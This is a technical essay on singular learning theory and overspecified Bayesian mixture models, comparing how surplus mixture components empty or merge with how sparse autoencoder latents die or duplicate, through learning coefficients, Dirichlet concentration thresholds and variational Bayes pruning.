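# Singular learning theory and the width of sparse autoencoders: are surplus latents pruned as surplus mixture components are?

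## Mixture models, sparse autoencoders and the problem of too many parts

A finite mixture model treats a population as several groups, each with its own probability distribution. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model, in the hope of splitting that activity into parts a person can interpret. With both tools, researchers have to choose the number of parts before fitting, usually without knowing what it should be.

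A Bayesian mixture with too many components can shrink the weights of the surplus ones towards zero as data accumulate, so overestimating their number does little harm. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry, explains why the weights shrink. SAEs with too many parts also tend to finish training with some that do nothing. Counting the remaining parts would give a rough estimate of how many separate things the network represents, but only if the idle parts are surplus in the same sense as empty mixture components.

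### Mixtures with spare components

A mixture of K components gives a data point x the probability density

$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, g(x;\eta_k).$$

Here g is a standard family of distributions, such as the normal, and η_k holds the m parameters of component k (for a normal distribution in one dimension, its mean and variance). The weights w_k are never negative and sum to one. Each data point is generated by picking component k with probability w_k, then drawing x from that component. *CliPS* (Malsiner-Walli, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Grün, 2026) illustrates this with three normal distributions centred on −3, 0 and 2, with weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so about half the data come from the middle one. The paper applies such models to groups of diabetes patients and patterns of wage mobility, among other things.

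The likelihood of a parameter setting is the density it gives to the whole data set, which is the product of p(x) over the data points. Before seeing the data, a Bayesian analyst also chooses a prior, which is a distribution over parameter settings. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, which is an updated distribution over all the settings rather than a single estimate.

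For the weights, the usual prior is the symmetric Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} w_k^{\alpha-1}.$$

Its single parameter, α, is called the concentration. At α = 1 every combination of weights is equally likely. As α falls towards zero, the prior puts more of its probability on combinations in which some weights are very small, while large values favour equal weights. The parameter acts like α imaginary data points added to each component. If n_k of the n real points belong to component k, its expected weight is (α + n_k)/(Kα + n). With ten components and 1,000 points, a component with no points has an expected weight of about 0.0001 when α is 0.1, and about 0.004 when α is 4, the value that Malsiner-Walli and colleagues use when they already know the number of groups.

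Now suppose the data really come from a single standard normal distribution, N(0,1), and the analyst fits two normal components with variance 1 and unknown means. Wang and Yang (2024), in *Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models via Variational Approximation*, use this case to show that two quite different settings reproduce the truth exactly:

$$1\cdot N(0,1)+0\cdot N(1,1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12\, N(0,1)+\tfrac12\, N(0,1).$$

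In the setting on the left, the spare component has zero weight, so its mean could be anything, even 50. On the right, both components have the correct mean, so the weight could be divided between them in any way, such as 0.9 and 0.1. The correct settings therefore form lines in parameter space, and the lines cross where the spare component has both zero weight and the correct mean.

This redundancy makes the mixture model singular. The Fisher information matrix measures how quickly the distribution changes as the parameters move. The distribution stays the same if the spare component has zero weight and its mean moves, or if two components are identical and weight moves from one to the other. In either case the matrix is zero along that direction, so it has no inverse. In a regular model the matrix always has an inverse, and different parameter values always give different distributions.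 Wang and Yang list neural networks, along with mixtures, among the singular models in wide use.

The standard theory of estimation fails when the solutions form a continuum. Relabelling doesn't cause this problem, because swapping the names of two components yields only separate points with the same distribution. In the example above, the error of the maximum likelihood estimate of a mean shrinks like n^(−1/4) instead of the usual n^(−1/2), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data instead of four. The Bayesian information criterion, a common score for comparing models, also fails, because its penalty counts every parameter as if each one mattered. Watanabe's theory replaces half the parameter count in that penalty with a quantity called the learning coefficient, λ.

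A mixture is overspecified when its number of components, K, exceeds the number in the true distribution, K\*. In *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, Rousseau and Mengersen describe the two families of solutions for any such mixture. A surplus component can empty, meaning its weight goes to zero, or merge, meaning it becomes a copy of another component and shares its weight. They prove that the prior on the weights can determine which occurs, and that a small α leads to emptying.

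This assumes that K\* exists. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), Watanabe calls a distribution realizable when some parameter setting matches it exactly. If no finite number of components can match the distribution, the mixture is misspecified and "surplus" has no obvious meaning.

### Sparse autoencoders and their width

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, one per neuron. A single neuron often responds to several different things. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

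One explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as a text being in French, and each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. When two features have nearly perpendicular directions, the presence of one looks like a faint presence of the other, which causes errors. These errors stay small if features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together.

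Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this by training tiny networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the networks represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, at narrower angles. The experiment shows that superposition can happen under ordinary training. It gives little evidence about how many features a real language model holds, and Elhage and colleagues were very unsure which results would carry over.

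An SAE tries to undo the packing. It has J hidden units, called latents, and usually J is much larger than the number of neurons. In the form that Bricken and colleagues use, it computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat x=b_d+\sum_{j=1}^{J} z_j\, d_j,\qquad \|d_j\|=1.$$

The encoder on the left turns the activations x into latent values z, and the ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder on the right rebuilds the activations as a sum of directions d_j, each multiplied by its latent's value. Training adjusts both to minimise

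$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + c\sum_{j=1}^{J} z_j,$$

averaged over many inputs. The reconstruction error comes first. The second term is the L1 penalty, which makes it costly for latents to be active and so leaves most of them at exactly zero on any one input. The coefficient c sets the trade-off. As Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains, the directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise cheat: make every direction ten times longer and every latent value ten times smaller, and the penalty falls tenfold with no change in the reconstruction.

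Many SAEs drop the penalty and use the TopK rule instead, which keeps the k largest latent values on each input and sets the rest to zero. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) introduced the rule for images. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. TopK fixes L0 at k, or just below if some of the k values are zero, while with an L1 penalty L0 depends indirectly on c.

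The researcher has to choose J, the width or dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons at widths from 512 to 131,072, and did most of their detailed analysis at 4,096. Some later SAEs have tens of millions of latents. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that such figures describe the dictionary, not the network, and that 30 million latents would not be evidence of 30 million features.

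Widening an SAE can produce dead, duplicate or split latents as well as new features. A dead latent never, or almost never, activates on the data. A duplicate latent has nearly the same direction as another and shares its role. In feature splitting, several more specific latents in a wide SAE replace one broad latent in a narrower one. In the standard example, separate latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII characters replace a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text.

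Nobody knows the right width, partly because nobody has an independent count of a trained network's features to compare it with. Reconstruction error can't identify the right width, because a wider dictionary can usually lower it further. Bricken and colleagues looked for an easily measured metric for whether an SAE was working, like test error for ordinary models, but found none that satisfied them. So people try a few widths and use their judgement to choose between them.

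Two papers from 2026 compared SAE dictionary sizes and chose very different ones. *Med-SegLens*, a study of networks that segment medical images, tried dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times the size of the input. The smallest gave broad, mixed latents and the largest gave fragmented ones, many of them dead, so it chose 16. *ELROND*, which applies SAEs to gradients from an image-generating model, tried multiples from 1 to 32 with k fixed at 32. The dictionary grew from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, but the number that fired at least once grew only from 1,497 to 9,228. The paper judged the extra capacity mostly wasted and chose a multiple of 1.

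The two choices were made for different data, so they do not contradict each other. But neither is based on an estimate of the number of features, and the *ELROND* figures would not provide one. Each doubling of the dictionary multiplied the number of active latents by between 1.41 and 1.49. In a mixture that emptied its surplus, the number of occupied components would level off at K\*, but the number of active latents did not level off within the range tested.

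### Where the two vocabularies meet

Mixture models and sparse autoencoders are still similar enough to compare term by term. A latent's firing frequency is the share of inputs on which it is active.

| Mixture model | Sparse autoencoder | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Latent | Each is one part of the model, with its own parameters |
| Number of components, K | Width, J | The analyst fixes both in advance |
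| Weight | Firing frequency | Weights sum to one; firing frequencies sum to L0 |
| Emptying | Death | In both, a part drops out of use |
| Merging | Duplication | In both, two parts do the work of one |
| Concentration, α | None | A standard SAE has no prior on firing frequencies |

Feature splitting is not in the table because it fits neither kind of surplus. The latents for base64 digits and base64 letters are both in use and are not copies of each other.

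Mixtures and SAEs combine their parts very differently, which the row on weights doesn't show. A mixture assigns each data point to one component. The analyst may be unsure which, but the probabilities sum to one, so raising one component's probability lowers the total for the others. An SAE adds several latents together on the same input. If inputs vary in twenty independent yes-or-no properties, an SAE can describe them with twenty latents, while a mixture with one component for every combination would need about a million components.

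Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, trains an SAE-like network whose units compete as mixture components do. The network has an encoder but no decoder, and its training signal divides each input among the units in shares that sum to one. On images of digits, the units became prototypes of digits, whereas an ordinary SAE learns pieces that are added together. Oursland had to add one penalty to stop units from dying and another to stop them from becoming redundant. These failures only loosely resemble the emptying and merging of mixture components, because the objective contains no mixing weights and no prior over them, so the dead units do not result from a Bayesian posterior.

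### What the analogy needs

For dead latents to tell us what empty components do, three things would have to hold, and each could fail on its own.

Surplus components in a mixture tend to empty because of averaging over parameter settings. Rousseau and Mengersen stress that the maximum likelihood estimate, which picks a single best setting, does not behave as stably. SAE training also returns a single setting, so any preference for fewer latents has to come from the loss itself, through the L1 penalty or the limit k.

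Even if the objective favours pruning, training may not be what produces it, because a latent can also die when the loss would be lower with it alive. Makhzani and Frey found that with a small k, training quickly assigned some units to groups of examples and kept reinforcing them, while the other units received no updates. Starting with a larger k and lowering it gradually let all the units train. Such deaths depend on the course of training and don't show how many units the data required.

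There may not be a true number of latents to prune to. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description. Even if a network has a definite number of features, an SAE can use more latents than that. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats training as dividing a fixed number of latents among features, where one feature can take several latents if each further reduces the error. Dorrell shows that an ideal dictionary of unlimited width keeps splitting until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent. In that limit, the number of latents in use depends on the data set and need not match the number of features in the network.

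## How the exact posterior empties or merges surplus components

Emptying and merging both reproduce the true distribution exactly, so which one the posterior favors depends on volume, meaning the prior probability of all the settings that fit nearly as well. Comparing the two volumes gives the threshold for α and the learning coefficient.

### The free energy

The marginal likelihood of a model is its likelihood averaged over the prior. The free energy, F_n, is minus the logarithm of that average, and Bayesian model comparison prefers the model with the lowest. Watanabe proved that, for a wide class of singular models with some setting that matches the truth,

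$$F_n = nL_n+\lambda\log n-(r-1)\log\log n+O_p(1).$$

L_n is the loss of a perfect parameter setting, which is the negative log of the true density averaged over the n data points. The learning coefficient λ determines the penalty for the model's complexity. Its multiplicity r is a whole number, often 1, in which case the log log n term vanishes. The last term stays bounded as n grows. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives the expansion in this form, along with the values λ = d/2 and r = 1 for a regular model with d parameters.

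The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) uses the regular value λ = d/2 for every model. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, explain where this value comes from. In a regular model the likelihood has a single Gaussian peak whose width shrinks like n^(−1/2) in each of d directions, so the volume under it shrinks like n^(−d/2). This adds (d/2) log n to the free energy. In a singular model the redundant directions stretch the peak into a ridge, so more of the prior mass lies on parameters that fit well, and λ can be much smaller than d/2. It can't be larger than d/2 if the prior density is smooth and positive everywhere.

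### Counting the volume

Suppose the truth is a single component g(x; η\*), and the analyst fits two:

$$p(x)=(1-w)\,g(x;\eta_1)+w\,g(x;\eta_2).$$

Each η has m parameters. With n data points, a parameter setting fits about as well as the truth only if its density is within about n^(−1/2) of the true one. Further away, its likelihood falls off exponentially. The marginal likelihood is therefore roughly the likelihood of the truth times the prior probability of the settings this close to it. If that probability shrinks like n^(−λ), the free energy rises by λ log n, so we need to find λ for each kind of solution.

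Take emptying first. For small w, and with δ₁ = η₁ − η\*, the error in the density is about

$$\delta_1\cdot\nabla g(x;\eta^*)+w\,\big[g(x;\eta_2)-g(x;\eta^*)\big].$$

Both terms have to be below n^(−1/2). That pins each of the m parameters in η₁ to within n^(−1/2), which has prior probability of order n^(−m/2). It also pins w below n^(−1/2), while η₂ can be anything. Near zero the Dirichlet prior on w has density proportional to w^(α−1), so the probability of such a small weight is of order

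$$\int_0^{n^{-1/2}}w^{\alpha-1}\,dw\;\propto\; n^{-\alpha/2}.$$

The exponents add up to m/2 + α/2.

In merging, w has an ordinary size such as 0.3 and both components sit close to η\*. A Taylor expansion, written here for m = 1, gives the error as

$$\big[(1-w)\delta_1+w\delta_2\big]\,g'+\tfrac12\big[(1-w)\delta_1^2+w\delta_2^2\big]\,g''.$$

The family is strongly identifiable if g and its first and second derivatives can't cancel one another. Each bracket must then be below n^(−1/2) on its own. For the g′ bracket, the weighted average of the two parameters must match the truth to within n^(−1/2), which again multiplies the prior mass by about n^(−m/2). But the g″ bracket contains squares, so the components can be as far apart as n^(−1/4), and this looser constraint on m parameters multiplies the prior mass by only about n^(−m/4).

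The shared cost of m/2 is the price of getting the one real component right. Whichever solution has the larger volume, and so the smaller exponent, dominates the average:

$$\lambda=\frac m2+\min\!\left(\frac\alpha2,\frac m4\right).$$

Emptying wins when α is below m/2 and merging wins when it is above. BIC would charge for all 2m + 1 parameters.

| Parameters per component, m | α | Exponent for emptying | Exponent for merging | λ | BIC's value |
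|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3.75 | 3 | 5.5 |

The difference from BIC is large in practice. With m = 1, a one-component model has λ = 1/2. Given 10,000 points from a single component and α = 1, the evidence favours one component over two by a factor of about n^(1/4), or 10. BIC would put the factor at 10,000. (Both figures ignore constants.)

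This argument requires strong identifiability, which holds for normal distributions with unknown mean and known variance. It fails when the variance is also unknown, because the second derivative of the density in the mean is proportional to its first derivative in the variance. A slightly smaller variance can then offset the effect of a spread of means, so merged configurations take up more volume than the count above allows.

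### Checking the count

For two normals with variance 1 and a uniform prior on the weight (m = 1, α = 1), the exact learning coefficient λ is 3/4 when the truth is one normal. Drton and Plummer take this value from work by Miki Aoyagi, and it agrees with the count. They also tested it by simulation, computing the marginal likelihood for samples of 50 to 100 points, with 200 samples at each size. Twice the log marginal likelihood (relative to the likelihood of the truth) should have a slope of −2λ when plotted against log n. For data from two well-separated normals, the slope was −2.98, close to the −3 that singular theory and BIC both predict. For data from one normal, it was −1.62, where singular theory predicts −1.5 and BIC predicts −3.

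The same reasoning covers any K and K\*, with each surplus component paying the cheaper of the two prices:

$$\lambda=\frac{mK^*+K^*-1}{2}+(K-K^*)\min\!\left(\frac\alpha2,\frac m4\right).$$

When m = 1 and α = 1, this simplifies to (3K\* + K − 2)/4. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) derives the same expression by a different route, as an upper bound on the learning coefficient for mixtures of binomial distributions.

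### Using λ to compare models

An analyst can't simply replace BIC's penalty with λ log n, because λ depends on K\*, the true number of components, which is unknown. Plugging in an estimate doesn't help much, because λ jumps between values as the true distribution changes. For example, it drops from 3/2 to 3/4 at the point where two components become one.

Drton and Plummer get round this with the singular BIC, which averages over the possible answers. Take one or two normal components with unknown means, and let L̂₁ and L̂₂ be their maximised likelihoods. The scores S₁ and S₂ solve

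$$S_1=\hat L_1n^{-1/2},\qquad S_2=\frac{S_1\,\hat L_2n^{-3/4}+S_2\,\hat L_2n^{-3/2}}{S_1+S_2}.$$

S₂ appears on both sides of the equation, which is a quadratic with exactly one positive solution. If the data come from one component, S₁ dominates the weights and the two-component model's penalty is about ¾ log n. If they come from two, L̂₁ is tiny and the penalty is the full 3/2 log n. The penalty is never heavier than BIC's, and in large samples the score differs from the true log marginal likelihood by a bounded amount.

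Ordinary BIC still finds the right number of components in many singular problems if the sample is large enough, because many different penalties would, but it errs towards models that are too small. Drton and Plummer give the example of choosing the rank of a coefficient matrix in regression, where BIC tends to pick too low a rank because its penalty is too large. The singular BIC needs a learning coefficient, or at least a bound on one, for every pair of models, and for many models nobody has worked these out.

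### Rousseau and Mengersen's theorem

Comparing models means fitting one for each K. It takes less computation to fit a single model with a generous K and let the posterior empty or merge the surplus components. A theorem by Rousseau and Mengersen (2011) gives the conditions under which this works. They allow each component its own concentration α_j.

- If every α_j is below m/2, the total weight of the K − K\* surplus components is less than n^(−1/2+ε), for any ε > 0, with posterior probability tending to one.
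- If every α_j is above m/2, the posterior probability of that emptied arrangement tends to zero, and two or more components merge while keeping non-negligible weights.

Besides the existence of K\*, the theorem has five conditions. The posterior must concentrate around the true density at a rate of about n^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor. The component family must be smooth and regular taken alone, certain ratios of densities must have finite moments, and a form of strong identifiability must hold. The prior must be continuous and positive, and must behave like a Dirichlet distribution when weights are small. The threshold applies to the exact posterior, and variational Bayes, a popular approximation to it, has a different threshold.

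The proof makes the volume count rigorous. Rousseau and Mengersen bound the prior mass along paths that approach the truth by emptying surplus components, at scale n^(−1/2), and along paths that approach it by merging them, at scale n^(−1/4). They describe the result as an effective dimension. An emptied component counts as α parameters instead of its actual m + 1, so it adds almost nothing to the effective dimension when α is near zero.

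Their simulations kept α at 1 and changed the number of parameters per component. Each fitted a mixture of two normals to between 100 and 5,000 points from a single normal distribution. When only the mean was unknown, α was above the threshold of 1/2. Both components' means approached zero, but the weights stayed unstable however large the sample. In two dimensions, with unknown means and variances, α was below the threshold and one component became effectively empty. A one-dimensional normal with unknown mean and variance has m = 2, so α = 1 was exactly at the threshold, and the weights behaved differently from one data set to the next.

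The volume count explains the instability. When the posterior favours merging, the weight w doesn't concentrate on a single value as n grows. Its posterior tends to a Beta(α − m/2, α − m/2) distribution, because a lighter component can be further from the truth. With m = 1 and α = 1, the lighter component has less than a tenth of the weight with probability about 41% in this limit.

Rousseau and Mengersen had no theorem for the threshold itself, α = m/2, but offered two guesses: that the posterior has no stable limit, and that the extra component eventually empties. For a strongly identifiable family, volume counting supports the second. Each order of magnitude of the surplus weight w between n^(−1/2) and 1 has about the same volume, which raises the multiplicity r to 2 and adds the log log n term. The share of the posterior with w above any fixed level therefore falls to zero, but only as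 fast as 1/log n. With a million data points, roughly two-thirds of the posterior would still have a surplus weight above 1%.

### Why more data do not overrule the prior

In most Bayesian problems the prior's influence fades because the likelihood sharpens with every new observation. With surplus components, however, the likelihood is flat along the whole set of perfect solutions. More data narrow the region around that set, but no part of the set ever fits better than another. The relative volume of the emptied and merged parts does change with n, and the prior on the weights controls how. Rousseau and Mengersen call this one of the few examples where the prior matters even to first order in the limit. A maximum likelihood fit doesn't involve volumes, so it has no such way to choose between emptying and merging.

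The posterior favours emptying a surplus component over merging it more strongly the further α is below the threshold m/2. The odds of emptying over merging grow like n^(m/4 − α/2). With m = 5 and α = 1, they are about 180 to 1 at 1,000 points. With m = 1 and α = 0.1, they are only about 4 to 1 at 1,000 points and 16 to 1 at a million. These figures are rough because they ignore constants, but they suggest that when components have few parameters, the preference for emptying can be weak even below the threshold.

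Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018), in *Model Selection for Mixture Models*, show both outcomes on real measurements of enzyme activity. They fitted three normal components, then four under each of two priors. With α = 4, the extra component split an existing one, dividing its weight of 0.61 into 0.38 and 0.23. With α = 0.5, the extra component had a weight of 0.012 and captured the largest observations. All three fitted curves were similar, and the one with the tiny component was nearly identical to the three-component curve. They thought it hard to say which described the data best. Nobody knows K\* for these data, so the tiny component might be surplus or might be a small real group.

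### Vanishing weights and the number of clusters

Counting clusters, the components that hold at least one data point, fails to estimate K\* correctly even when the theorem's conditions hold. A surplus weight of about n^(−1/2) tends to zero, but a component with that weight still receives about n × n^(−1/2) = √n data points, or around 140 at n = 20,000.

Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022) proved in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* that if a mixture has a fixed α and a fixed K that is too large, the posterior probability of the correct number of clusters does not converge to one. They also ran simulations with three normal components in the plane and K = 10. Each component had five parameters, so m/2 = 2.5, though this is only a guide because the covariances were unknown. The table gives the posterior mean of the number of clusters.

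| Data points | α = 0.01 | α = 1 | α = 2.5 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 3.04 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| 2,000 | 3.07 | 8.1 | 9.98 | 9.99 |
| 20,000 | 3.01 | 8.7 | about 10 | about 10 |

In the α = 1 column, the surplus weights shrank, as the theorem implies they should below the threshold, but the count moved steadily away from three.

Volume also explains this column. A good fit requires a surplus component's weight to be below n^(−1/2), but for the component to hold no data, its weight must be below about 1/n, which is far smaller. Under the Dirichlet prior, the chance that a weight already below n^(−1/2) is also below 1/n is roughly n^(−α/2). For n = 20,000, that chance is 0.7% at α = 1, so nearly every surplus component holds some data, and 95% at α = 0.01. The count at α = 0.01 must also fail eventually as n grows, but the chance falls to a half only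 when n reaches about 10^60.

The density estimate stays accurate throughout, because moving √n points out of 20,000 into a spurious component barely changes the fitted curve. Alamichel and colleagues list results showing that overspecified mixtures recover both the true density and the true set of weights and parameters, in the sense that the surplus weight goes to zero. The number of clusters is much less robust, because a component with one data point counts as much as a component with half of them.

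### Recovering the count

One remedy is a very small α. van Havre, White and colleagues (2015), in *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components*, set α as low as 0.5^30, about one in a billion, so that surplus components would hold no data. A prior this extreme breaks the posterior into isolated peaks, and ordinary sampling algorithms get stuck on one of them. Their method therefore runs several samplers in parallel, with α ranging from 30 down to the target value, and lets neighbouring samplers swap states. They report accurate counts of the components when the sample is large enough.

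Alternatively, α can be estimated from the data. Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone (2026), in *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning*, studied the value that maximises the marginal likelihood. They proved that in overspecified mixtures this value shrinks to zero at least as fast as log log n / log n, so it eventually falls below the threshold, where surplus components empty. Convergence is slow, though. In their example, with ten components fitted to 400 points from two well-separated normals, the threshold was 1 and the estimated value was 0.63, whereas the value that makes two clusters most probable under the prior was about 0.02. Rizzelli and colleagues leave open whether the posterior count converges to K\* when α is chosen this way.

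A third approach leaves the posterior unchanged and corrects the number of components afterwards. Guha and colleagues' Merge-Truncate-Merge algorithm takes a mixture drawn from the posterior, merges components that are close together and removes those with little weight. The thresholds for closeness and weight depend on n, through the rate at which the posterior approaches the truth. Alamichel and colleagues proved that the resulting number of components is consistent for overspecified mixtures, with no restriction on α.

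The algorithm has a tuning constant, c, which the theory doesn't say how to set. In the simulations, some value of c gave three components at every sample size, but surplus components remained if c was too small, and the algorithm deleted everything if c was too large. Alamichel and colleagues suggest trying a range of values and looking for a plateau where the count stays the same. They tried this on 190 blood measurements in which an earlier analysis had found two groups. Plateaus at two appeared for most values of α, but at α = 0.01 the count went straight from three to one. The method therefore needs a threshold and some judgement, as a count of dead latents does.

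Putting a prior on K also gives a consistent estimate of the number of components, and is arguably the cleanest solution when that number is finite. It has traditionally been harder to compute, although newer algorithms have made it less difficult.

### Infinitely many components

A Dirichlet process mixture has infinitely many components, the extreme case of overspecification. Their weights come from a stick-breaking process, in which the first component gets a random share of the total, the second gets a random share of what is left, and so on. A larger α means smaller shares and so more components with noticeable weight. Earlier work had shown that these models overestimate the number of clusters when α is fixed, and many statisticians considered this a serious defect.

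Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, shows that when the data come from K\* components that differ only in location, the total weight beyond the first K\* components vanishes at a rate of nearly n^(−1/2), as in a finite mixture that empties its surplus. The proof needs no upper limit on α. A Dirichlet process is the limit of finite mixtures with M components and a concentration of α/M each, and as M grows that concentration falls below any threshold. The volume count also carries over, with all the surplus components together adding a penalty of α/2 in Ascolani's bound on the marginal likelihood.

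The number of clusters still grows in proportion to α log n, at least when α is large enough for the proof to work, but the share of the data outside the first K\* components tends to zero. The posterior therefore consists of K\* large clusters, one for each true component, and a slowly growing collection of very small ones. The data determine the posterior for weights above about n^(−1/2), and the prior determines it for smaller weights. Truncating the infinite mixture at any fixed number of components no smaller than K\* preserves the accuracy of the estimated density, weights and locations. The cutoff has to grow like log n to reproduce the clusters as well.

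## How variational Bayes removes surplus components

Computing the exact posterior of a mixture takes a lot of computation because any data point could have come from any component. With 1,000 points and ten components, there are 10^1000 possible assignments. Variational Bayes approximates the posterior with the closest distribution from a simpler family. In Wang and Yang's test on gene-expression data from 320 cells, the variational fit took 11 seconds, while nested sampling, a standard way to compute the marginal likelihood, hadn't converged after 30 hours.

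With the simplification, surplus components still empty when α is small, but the threshold for α rises from m/2 to (m+1)/2, and the components empty more completely.

### The mean-field approximation

Let S be the list of labels recording which component each point came from, and let θ hold the weights and component parameters. For any distribution q over both,

$$\log p(X)=E_q\big[\log p(X,S,\theta)-\log q(S,\theta)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(S,\theta\mid X)\big).$$

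The first term on the right is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the posterior and is never negative. The ELBO therefore never exceeds the log marginal likelihood, and raising the ELBO brings q closer to the posterior.

The mean-field approximation requires q(S,θ) = q(S)q(θ), which makes the labels S and parameters θ independent. In the exact posterior they depend on each other, so moving a spare component's mean to the right changes which points are likely to carry its label. Under the mean-field approximation, the label probabilities depend only on an average over the component's possible positions.

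### One round of updates

The usual algorithm holds q(θ) fixed while it finds the best q(S), then does the reverse, and repeats. Neither step can lower the ELBO. Take normal components with variance 1 in m dimensions, and give each unknown mean a standard normal prior. The responsibility r_ik is the probability that point i belongs to component k, and n_k is the sum of component k's responsibilities, so it acts as a count of points. The label step sets

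$$r_{ik}\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\psi(n_k+\alpha)-\psi(n+K\alpha)-\tfrac12\|x_i-\bar\mu_k\|^2-\tfrac{m}{2(n_k+1)}\Big),$$

using the counts from the round before. The parameter step then recomputes n_k and the average position μ̄_k from the new responsibilities.

The first two terms in the exponent are the expected log weight of component k. The digamma function ψ is the derivative of the log of the gamma function, and exp ψ(x) is close to x − ½ unless x is small. A component with n_k points is therefore weighted as though it had about n_k + α − ½. The ½ is subtracted because the weight is uncertain, and the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average. The last term similarly accounts for uncertainty about the mean, and lowers the effective count by about another m/2 points.

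If several components sit on top of one another, the distance term is the same for all of them and cancels. Each one's count then changes, before rescaling to a total of n, by roughly

$$n_k\;\to\;n_k+\alpha-\frac{m+1}{2}.$$

When α is below (m+1)/2, every duplicate loses the same number of points, which is a larger fraction of a small component than of a large one. Rescaling then restores the lost points in proportion to size, so small components shrink and large ones grow. When α is above (m+1)/2, the counts move towards equality.

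For example, suppose 1,000 points from one normal distribution have a sample mean of zero, and two components with m = 1 both sit at zero. One holds 980 points and the other 20. With α = 0.1, the smaller component drops to 19.2 points after one round. It loses a larger fraction of its points each round as it empties. Once it is down to 2 points, the next five rounds leave 1.38, 0.82, 0.37, 0.09 and 0.002. With α = 2, the smaller component instead grows from 20 points to about 21 after one round.

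The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which computes maximum likelihood estimates, would leave the counts at 980 and 20 indefinitely. It has no uncertainty terms, so duplicates can share the points in any proportion. Attias (1999) notes in *Inferring Parameters and Structure of Latent Variable Models by Variational Bayes* that the variational updates become EM in the limit of large samples. The uncertainty terms take a fixed number of points from each component, which hardly affects a component with thousands of points but eliminates one with only two.

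Pruning doesn't require a prior on the weights. In 2001 Adrian Corduneanu and Christopher Bishop dropped that prior and set the weights to the values that maximised the bound. This removes the digamma penalty, but the penalty of m/2 points for uncertainty in the means remains, so small duplicates still shrink.

### What an empty component costs

The same threshold appears in the coefficient of log n in the ELBO. A component that shares the data lowers the ELBO by about ((m+1)/2) log n, where each of its m parameters adds 1/2 to the coefficient and its weight adds another 1/2. An empty component lowers it by α log n, because its weight must be below about 1/n and the Dirichlet prior gives such weights a probability of order n^(−α).

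Kariya and Watanabe (2019), in *Testing Homogeneity for Normal Mixture Models*, worked this out in detail for a small case. They fixed one component at the true distribution, N(0,1), and let the other have an unknown mean. The penalty is log n for sharing the data between the components and α log n for emptying the free one, so the solution switches at α = 1, which is (m+1)/2 for m = 1. Above α = 1, the free component's share of the data settles at (α − 1)/(2α − 3/2), or 40% when α = 2. They point out that a test for a second component therefore detects a second cluster of comparable size when α is large, but a few outliers when α is small.

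Under the exact posterior, the penalty is only (α/2) log n for emptying a surplus component and (m/4) log n for merging it. Both penalties are larger under the mean-field approximation because q can't follow the ridge of good solutions. The exact posterior can leave a weight of n^(−1/2) on a surplus component because the labels depend on the component's position. When q treats the labels as independent of that position, any point assigned to a component whose position is uncertain fits badly on average, so the component can keep a few points at most.

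Watanabe and Watanabe (2006), in *Stochastic Complexities of Gaussian Mixtures in Variational Bayesian Approximation*, bounded the total cost for normal components with known variance. When α is at most (m+1)/2, the coefficient of log n lies between

$$(K-1)\alpha+\frac m2\qquad\text{and}\qquad (K-K^*)\alpha+\frac{mK^*+K^*-1}{2}.$$

When α is larger, both bounds equal (mK + K − 1)/2, the same as BIC's penalty. Their prior also has a centre and a precision for the component means, but only α affects the leading term. In 2007 they extended the bounds to other exponential families, including the multinomial and exponential distributions.

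The upper bound comes from a solution that uses K\* components and empties the rest. The lower bound is the penalty for a solution with a single occupied component, and it does not specify how badly such a solution fits. The bounds differ by (K\* − 1)((m+1)/2 − α), which is too much to guarantee that the highest ELBO identifies the right K.

### Closing the gap

Wang and Yang proved that the upper bound gives the right value:

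$$\lambda_{\mathrm{MF}}=\begin{cases}(K-K^*)\alpha+\dfrac{mK^*+K^*-1}{2}, & \alpha<\dfrac{m+1}{2},\\[2ex]\dfrac{mK+K-1}{2}, & \alpha\ge\dfrac{m+1}{2}.\end{cases}$$

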